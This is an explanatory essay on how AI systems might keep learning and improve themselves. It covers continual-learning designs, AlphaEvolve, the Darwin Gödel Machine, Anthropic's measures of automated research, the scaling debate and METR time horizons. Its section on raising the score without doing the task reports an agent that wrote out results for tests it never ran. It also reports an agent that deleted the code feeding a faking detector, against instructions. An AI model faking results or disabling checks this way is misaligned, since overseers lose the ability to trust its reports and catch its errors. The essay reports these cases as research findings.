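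Suppose the memory is a single number m that predicts the value as m × k, and that both the key and the value are 1. If m is 0, the slope is −2, and with θ at 0.1 the memory rises by 0.2. If m is 0.9, the slope is −0.2 and the memory rises by 0.02. With η at 0.5, half of each change applies again at the next token, which helps the model retain what follows a surprising event. With α at 0.01, half of a stored memory fades within 69 tokens. The model sets θ, η and α separately for each token, so it can clear the memory when the subject changes. It learns before release how to set them, and while reading it changes only the memory network.

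The team trained versions with 170 million to 760 million parameters. In one test of finding a fact in 16,000 tokens of distracting text, the best version scored 95.2%, while three rival designs that also compress the past scored zero. Removing the forgetting mechanism lowered the memory network's accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%. *Titans* came without code, and according to *Titans Revisited* (2025) it left several design choices unclear, which made the results hard to reproduce.

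Titans also leaves the original problem unsolved. *ATLAS* (2025), which proposes a similar memory, notes that once the system clears the memory, the model typically carries nothing it has learned over to a new text. Titans is therefore more a way to handle very long inputs than a way to learn from one month to the next.

### Hope and learning at several speeds

*Nested Learning* treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. An ordinary transformer has only the two extremes, since attention responds to every token and the feed-forward networks never change after training. Hope, the design that the paper introduces, adds speeds in between. It passes the output of a Titans-style memory through a chain of feed-forward blocks, and block b changes only once every C_b tokens:

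$$\theta_b^{\text{new}} = \theta_b^{\text{old}} - \sum_{\text{last } C_b \text{ tokens}} \eta_t \, \nabla \text{loss}_t$$

In this formula θ stands for the block's parameters and η for the step size. If three blocks have intervals of 16, 512 and 8,192 tokens, over a text of 8,192 tokens they change 512 times, 16 times and once. The fastest block adapts to the current paragraph and soon overwrites what it learned. The slowest keeps what was useful across the whole text, so it may still hold something that a faster block has lost. In Hope's version of the Titans memory, unlike the original, the parts that compute the keys, values and step sizes also change during reading.

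The team trained Hope from scratch and compared it with other designs:

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on language and common-sense tests (1.3 billion parameters) | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Finding one number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Finding the right line among similar ones in 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% |

Hope did best on the general tests but was much worse than the transformer at finding an exact detail, because it compresses its input instead of keeping every token available as a transformer does. A variant that kept full attention and added only the multi-speed blocks scored 60.8% on the last test, about the same as the transformer.

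The best evidence on forgetting comes from adapting existing models. The team converted versions of Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters so that their feed-forward blocks could change at different speeds, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, a model learned to translate from two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, using material in its input. An ordinary model, without the extra speeds, lost nearly everything it had learned when it had to learn one language after the other. Hope, with three extra levels of memory, almost matched the ordinary model's results from learning each language separately.

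That is an improvement, but a sequence of two languages is short compared with years of work. *Nested Learning* says that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved". A network of limited size has to lose some information to make room for more.

### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method from MIT in which a model writes the material it is finetuned on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues compare this to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications, called a self-edit. A program finetunes the model on the self-edit and then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text. Self-edits that lead to better answers earn a reward, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write others like them.

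This raised accuracy on the questions from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own material worked better than material from GPT-4.1. In a later comparison in *Language Models Need Sleep*, finetuning without self-written material raised accuracy only from 31.9% to 33.4%, so rewriting seems to matter a great deal.

SEAL also helped a model with 1 billion parameters choose how to train itself on ARC puzzles. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the team had selected because the model could solve them with the right training settings. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the program tried 15 self-edits for each training puzzle, each with its own finetuning run and test.

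SEAL's reward depends only on the new task, so it does not protect older knowledge. The two-parameter example has the same weakness. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, including the software around the model, but SEAL allows only new training data and settings.

Google's sleep method, from June 2026, combines ideas from Hope and SEAL. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues argue that Hope only postpones forgetting because it has to fit new knowledge into the same space. Their model periodically stops taking input and activates unused parameters in a slower block. It then trains those parameters to reproduce what a faster block has learned. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes its own training material, much as SEAL does, and learns to write more of whatever improves its results.

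On SEAL's question-answering test, the sleep method scored 48.9%, against 46.7% for SEAL. Without dreaming, the sleep method scored 35.7%, so most of its gain on this test came from the material the model wrote itself. On the ARC puzzles, the method scored 80%. Under SEAL's protocol of five attempts at each of eight puzzles, that is three more successful attempts out of 40 than SEAL. The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters.

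### Notes between sessions

The third route does not change the model's parameters. At the end of a session, the model or its harness writes a summary, and the next session starts with the relevant notes in the input. If a coding assistant discovers that a project's tests fail unless a certain database is running, it can leave a note and avoid the mistake next time. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts this as continual learning if experience leads to a lasting improvement in the system's behavior.

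People can read, correct or delete notes, and adding one cannot damage the model's other abilities. Keeping separate notes for each user also takes little storage. By contrast, a personal copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copies for a million users would need 16 petabytes. Developers can reduce this by storing only a small set of changes for each user, as SEAL does, but even these would take up far more space than a page of text.

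Notes help only if the system writes down the right thing and later finds it. Some skills are also hard to put into words. A model that relies on notes has to reread them in every session, whereas someone who has spoken Manchu for a year can talk without consulting a grammar before each sentence.

### What laboratories deploy

Leading laboratories still rely mainly on notes and long inputs. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which presented the sleep method to a wider audience in October 2026, described deployed language models as largely static, with no knowledge of anything after a fixed date. Lawfare explains that computer scientists have not yet made continual learning robust enough to build into today's large models. According to Turing Post, a 2026 survey of the field similarly found that current methods work only in limited settings.

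Safety is another reason for caution. Developers now test a fixed model and then release it. If the model kept learning, the test results would gradually stop applying to the version people were using. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, illustrates this problem with an imaginary coding assistant. Transformer warns that, with enough updates, even well-meaning users would probably make a model forget its original training.

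### Whether notes are enough

Khoja and Hiscott, who expect long-term memory to need a breakthrough, suggest that the solution may involve lasting changes to the parameters. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AGI later than many people at leading laboratories did, and that the first reason he gave was the lack of continual learning. The article adds, however, that AGI could arrive sooner than expected if methods like these scale and no other major obstacle appears.

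Others expect better use of the input to solve much of the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that "models learn within the context" and that developers might train them specifically to do this well. But he also suggested that a model could update its parameters while working through a long input, so the two camps partly overlap. The results on ARC-AGI-3 support the case for keeping notes, since GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with a harness that kept fuller records. Those games are much shorter than a job, though, and they test working out a few rules more than building up a skill.

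I think notes could be enough for most facts and procedures, and that the case for changing parameters is strongest for skills that take long practice. The test with Manchu and Kalamang seems to support this view, but a much larger model might have handled both languages in its input. A fairer comparison would give two copies of a leading model the same work for several months. Both would keep notes, but only one would also have its parameters updated. The comparison would then test both copies on new tasks and on what they could do at the start.

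## AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AI that improves AI

Hope keeps learning after its release, but people designed its learning method, as they did the transformer, GRPO and Dreamer. Some researchers want to automate this design work. They build processes that search for better algorithms or agents, and expect general intelligence to come from the search rather than from human design.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

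In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) contrasted two routes to general AI. On the manual route, researchers discover parts of intelligence such as attention, memory and planning one at a time, and eventually combine them. Clune thought combining them would be extraordinarily difficult, because dozens of parts would affect one another in ways that are hard to debug. On the other route, an AI-generating algorithm would learn the parts by searching for network architectures, learning algorithms and environments worth learning in.

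The history of computer vision supports this idea. Researchers designed features such as edge detectors by hand until about 2012, when networks that learned their own features began to work better. Clune's other evidence is evolution, a simple process that produced human minds. It shows that such a search can succeed, but it used what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", so it doesn't show that researchers could run one.

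Clune thought this route was more likely to reach general intelligence first, though with high uncertainty, partly because it could use ever more computing power. Scaled next-word prediction has since proved able to use ever more computing power too. It combines the two routes, because people designed the transformer but it learns its abilities in training.

### Training in generated worlds

Clune considered the search for environments the hardest part and the least studied. DeepMind attempted it with XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built each goal from simple conditions, such as being near, seeing or holding something. A goal might be "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent". The player earns a reward of 1 at every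 moment when all the conditions of at least one option hold:

$$r(s) = \max_{i}\, \min_{j}\, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

Here s is the state of the world, and φ is 1 if condition j of option i is true and 0 if it is false. Hide and seek needs only one condition, since the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's goal is the opposite.

The training program kept adjusting the mix of tasks to the agent's current performance. This mattered a lot because an agent learns little from tasks it always or never solves. After playing 700,000 different games, the agent earned some reward on every test task a person could solve, including capture the flag, which it had never played. This is a low bar, since one successful moment out of the 900 in a game would be enough. Further training provides stronger evidence. About 30 minutes on a new game could improve the agent drastically, while an agent trained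 on that game from scratch often failed completely.

A successor, AdA, could try each task several times. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared it with people on 30 unfamiliar tasks. Through in-context learning, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as fast as the people did. But every XLand task has the same controls and physics, and a few kinds of object. The agents became general within a space that people had designed, and these results are no evidence that they could do anything outside it.

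### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from May 2025, searches for programs instead of training an agent. It resembles the program search that some ARC competitors used, except that a language model suggests the changes. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. The system then repeats these steps:

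1. It picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The system adds the best working programs to the database, where they can become parents.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system preserves variety in its database by evolving several populations separately and by keeping the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. If it kept only the top scorers, the database would soon fill with near copies of one program.

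The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computation in a neural network. The ordinary method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. This saves about 2% on 4×4 matrices, and the saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices, five rounds use about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

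Google also put some of AlphaEvolve's programs into use. One, a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it 20% of the time. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips.

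The method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. However, the method needs an evaluator to score solutions. Google DeepMind could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, because a mathematical construction is usually easy to score. But designing the score can be the hard part even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and adjusting scores before AlphaEvolve's solutions were valid.

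### An agent that edits itself

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, but its own code stays the same. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a more ambitious design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. It started with one programming agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a harness that could run commands and edit files.

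In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analysed the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new agent on programming tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it did well. Any agent that could still edit code went into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

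The main test was SWE-bench, which gives an agent real bug reports from open-source projects and checks its repairs with the projects' own tests. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%. One useful change let it replace a particular piece of text, where the original agent had to rewrite the entire file. Another had it make several attempts and choose the best. To find out what the self-editing and the archive contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran the system without them. Polyglot is a second test, with tasks in several programming languages:

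| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the top-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-editing: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: only the latest agent is available | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress, because one bad edit spoiled everything that followed. In the full system, scores along the line that led to the best agent fell twice before they rose again. Self-editing mattered less, since a system whose editor never improved still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. But there is some direct evidence that better agents were also better editors, since 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every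 change.

These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the best agent was chosen and scored on the same tasks. On the complete Polyglot test, it scored 30.7%, not 38%.

### Raising the score without doing the task

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. The invented log then became part of its input, and the agent carried on as if its code had passed. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault. The agent's code wrote a marker in the log whenever it used a tool, and a separate program flagged any marker in the model's own text as a sign of faking.

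One agent got a perfect score after only two rounds of changes by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The checker then had nothing to detect, but the model could still fake its test results. Another agent earned 1.67 out of 2 legitimately. The team had hidden the checking code from the agents, and says such tricks were more common when the agents could read it.

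*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, a Japanese company that took part in the project, says the trick was easy to catch because the archive records every change. That worked for a small program that people could read, but catching such tricks would be harder with thousands of changes a day. AlphaEvolve's matrix method is safer in this respect because anyone can use algebra to check that it gives the right answer.

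A search for general intelligence would need a score that rewards breadth, and researchers have not agreed on one. A search scored on ARC puzzles or office tasks could produce a specialist in those tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over to some extent between two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, but the one that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

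### A fixed model inside the loop

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine left their language models unchanged while they ran, so most of their general competence came from pretraining on human writing rather than from the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved only the harness, the code around the model, and how much a harness helps depends on the model. The harness it evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%, but OpenAI's o3-mini's only from 23% to 33%. On Polyglot, a harness evolved with o3-mini added little more than one percentage point to the score of either of the Claude models tested.

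Better models later surpassed this result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models can do well on such tests with simpler harnesses, and SWE-bench has since become too easy to distinguish the leading models.

Later systems removed some of the other restrictions. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its own rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer designs such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants. This makes sense because an agent that is good at fixing bugs may not be good at designing better agents.

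Letting the loop retrain the model would remove the largest restriction, but each round would take far more compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine already needed about two weeks for one run on SWE-bench without training any model.

### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

AI companies now use their models throughout the development of new ones, with people in charge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

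IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured AI's part in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. At level 5, AI needs no people. None of the work reached level 5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

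The rise from under 1% to 26% may look more sudden than it was. The figure counts only work above a cutoff, much as early tests of GPT-3 counted only sums with every digit right. If Claude was already close to counting as the leader in many categories, a modest improvement could have pushed them all past the cutoff in a few months. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own model, though the company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

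The percentage measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then examined the question with access to private company data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence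 had several plausible readings.

### Models that work on training

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small network and asking it to make the code run faster. *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run shouldn't be expected to become 52 times faster. Still, Claude now far exceeds people on this kind of task, where the goal is fixed and the result is easy to measure.

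Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. If those two models scored 60% and 80%, closing 97% of the gap would mean reaching 79.4%. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% with a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

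The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as two people work in a week. The method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

### When improvements compound

For progress to feed on itself, an improvement has to make the next one easier to find, and by enough to make up for the problems getting harder. Suppose that each breakthrough doubles the speed of research and that the first takes a year. The outcome depends on how much more work each new doubling needs than the last:

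| Work for each new doubling | Years for the first four doublings | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | Accelerates |
| 2 times the last | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Steady |
| 3 times the last | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 | Slows down |

Even in the table's last row, AI improves AI throughout, so examples of self-improvement do not show that progress will accelerate. The Darwin Gödel Machine's single 80-round run on SWE-bench is too short to show which row it fits, and its score also could not have exceeded 100%.

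The table assumes that every part of research speeds up together. If only a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If f, the share of research being sped up, is 80%, research can go at most five times faster, however fast that part becomes. AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this saved only 1% of the training time because the operation made up about 5% of the total. Anthropic met the same limit in the second quarter of 2026, when its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024 and people could not review it fast enough.

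How much this matters for AI research is disputed. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic's researchers guessed that AI had multiplied their output by about four, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about 5 times faster labour, not 40. In Amdahl's formula, 5 corresponds to an f of 63% and 40 to an f of 51%, so a fairly small disagreement about how far progress depends on labour determines whether a doubling is close or remote.

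Most of the rest is computing power and the time that experiments take. An AI researcher can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but running them still requires chips, and a large training run takes months. Small experiments need less of both, but Lourie and colleagues found that forecasts based on them became unreliable for models more than about ten times larger. The agents' result on weak supervision similarly failed to carry over to large models. Computing power is not a fixed limit on progress, because better algorithms could get more out of each chip and AI could choose its experiments more carefully. But the need for it makes faster thinking alone unlikely to speed up progress by the same factor.

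The remaining bottleneck is judgement about which problems and results matter. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would do, without showing them what happened next. A separate Claude model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

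Anthropic replies that most progress comes from the routine work of scaling up a system, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that judgement may improve like other abilities. The claim about routine work is plausible, and automating that work would be enough for a laboratory to move much faster with people still choosing the direction. A loop that ran without people would also need to detect when a higher score no longer meant a better system, as the researchers did when they read the Darwin Gödel Machine's code.

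## Whether scaling existing methods is enough

Anthropic holds that most progress comes from scaling up a system, finding what breaks and fixing it. This view falls on one side of an older dispute, among people who think AI developers already have the methods general intelligence requires and mainly need to apply them on a larger scale. Their opponents think at least one important idea is missing. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "scaling" can mean several things.

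### Three claims about scaling

| Claim | What would be enough for AGI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next-token prediction with larger models, more text and more compute | Important skills that appear only after other kinds of training |
| Reinforcement | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning on more and more tasks | Skills that stay confined to tasks like those in training |
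| Engineering | Both kinds of training, plus tools, notes, better data and better harnesses | A weakness that years of such work fail to remove |

Someone can reject the pretraining claim and still accept the engineering claim, which allows developers to do far more. R1-Zero is evidence against the pretraining claim as a guide to practice, since reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's mathematics. A much larger base model might have done as well without reinforcement learning, but the leading laboratories have gone ahead with it before settling that question.

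The engineering claim has a different weakness. It is hard to refute because what counts as an existing method changes over time. Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning would have counted as a new idea in 2020, but it is an existing method today. A defender who reclassifies each invention as an existing method after the fact can never be proved wrong. To be testable, the claim has to mean that developers can reach AGI without another idea as important as the transformer.

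Surveys rarely separate these claims. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Some respondents may have been thinking of GPT-4's pretraining, and others of a reasoning model with tools. The result is good evidence that researchers doubted the pretraining claim, but weaker evidence about the other two, and it predates the results of 2026.

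Clearer terms would not end the dispute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. People in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. (Language models did most of the drafting of this RAND report, and the human researchers checked and revised it.)

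### The record of general methods

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew what he called "the bitter lesson" from 70 years of AI research: building human knowledge into systems helps for a while, but general methods that use growing computing power eventually do better. In chess, massive search beat programs designed around human understanding of the game. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

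Events since 2019 fit the lesson well. Language models now handle translation, question answering and much of programming, each of which once had its own specialised systems. But the lesson is about which kind of method works best, and people still had to invent those methods. Unless next-token prediction and reinforcement learning are already general enough, the lesson doesn't support the claim that scaling them is sufficient.

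The laboratories also extrapolate from past progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources yields about the same improvement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that anyone who simply extended the curves would expect human-level systems by 2026 or 2027. By then both companies were relying on reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as pretraining, so these forecasts depend on the reinforcement and engineering claims. The forecasts are weakest in their choice of curve, because a laboratory can only extrapolate what it knows how to measure.

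Some newer evidence suggests that ordinary engineering work has mattered more than new designs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel funded a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and network architectures from 2019 to 2026. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) reports that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic text. This favours the engineering claim, although the leading laboratories' private datasets may have improved for other reasons.

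### What the critics think is missing

By 2025 Sutton himself thought language models were the wrong starting point. That September he told Patel that they learn to imitate what a person would say, but have no goal in the outside world and cannot be surprised by it. An animal acts, observes the result and adjusts throughout its life. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience in this way to overtake models built on human text, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

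Sutton's objection is strongest against the pretraining claim. Reinforcement learning gives a model a goal and feedback, but only on tasks that developers have selected, and this training normally stops before the model is released. Designs that keep learning after release, such as Hope, come closer to what Sutton wants, though they also begin with human text.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was going back from an age of scaling to an age of research, only with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He imagined one student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He thought current models resembled the first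 student, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find. He expected existing methods to keep improving but fall short of a system that can learn like a person, which he guessed was 5 to 20 years away.

Sutskever therefore rejects all three claims. The best reply is that a machine can practise almost everything for 10,000 hours, so it may not need to generalise as well as a person. That approach would work for programming, where practice takes little time and a computer can check the result, but it would work badly for running a company, where one attempt takes years.

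Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks won't be reliable unless they work together with symbols, meaning explicit rules, variables and records that a program can manipulate exactly. He expects a pure next-token predictor to keep stating falsehoods and making elementary mistakes, however large it gets. When leading models started to write and run their own code, Marcus counted this as support for his view, though defenders of scaling could also claim it as evidence for theirs. A language model with a code interpreter is already partly symbolic, so his position contradicts the pretraining claim but is compatible with some versions of the engineering claim.

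Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack the ability to make conceptual leaps. They are good at finding patterns in data and deriving consequences from premises, but general relativity began with a new premise, which Einstein reached partly by imagining what a person in free fall would feel. It is not obvious that pattern-finding or deduction can supply such a premise. Like LeCun's argument about sensory data, Zahavy's does not rule out systems that can simulate the physical world, so it counts mainly against the pretraining and reinforcement claims.

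### The mathematics of 2026

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to being able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that 20 years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have called that the time to panic.

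On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That means it solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which is extraordinary for research problems. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project. In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem and probably the most famous open question in mathematics.

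Both optimists and sceptics misjudged the timing of AI's progress in mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That forecast was wrong by less than a year. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not soon write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

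These results are strong evidence that existing methods are useful, but it is less clear which ones. Proofs suit reinforcement learning because a program can check them, so the results seem to support the reinforcement claim most. But OpenAI has not published how it trained the model. A single prompt shows that people gave little guidance on each problem, but not how many attempts the system made, whether several copies of the model checked one another's work, or how much computation each problem took. If a harness organised the attempts and checking, much of the credit belongs to engineering. If OpenAI used an unpublished training method, the results could even support the critics who said that a new idea was necessary.

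The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, says there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, so a system can apparently achieve a great deal without it. Both are right, and Zahavy's argument still holds, since people had posed these problems and decided what would count as an answer. But solving a set problem is not entirely separate from coming up with new ideas, because a difficult proof can require new concepts. Patel suggests a cleaner test, which is to train a model only on text written up to 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity. Success on that test would be much harder to reconcile with Zahavy's argument than many more proofs would be.

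The results also don't resolve Sutskever's complaint. As Patel puts it, GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. A student who had spent 10,000 hours on mathematics and nothing else would have much the same strengths and limits.

### Time horizons and reliability

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of work. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long each task takes them. It then fits a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to that time. A model's 50% horizon is the human completion time at which its chance of success on the curve is 50%.

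*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of training compute. It had not slowed by November. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, which was close, although METR changed the tasks in the meantime.

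Half the time is a low standard for most work. In August 2025 GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to figures in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points are enough to recover the curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{0.81}}$$

Here t is how long the task takes a person and h is the 50% horizon. If the newest models' curve has the same shape, their horizons at other levels of reliability would be:

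| Reliability | GPT-5 | A model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | about 5 hours |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 6 minutes |

The bottom row is only a rough guide, because it depends on a part of the curve with little data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The table does support Marcus's complaint about reliability, because it shows that a model with an impressive 50% horizon may be reliable only on much shorter tasks. But the complaint could quickly lose force. The 80% horizon is about two and a half doublings behind the 50% horizon, so at the current pace a model will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that its predecessor of nine months earlier completed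 half the time. METR has found very similar trends at the two levels.

Repeated attempts do not always help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. According to the essay on underestimated capabilities, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

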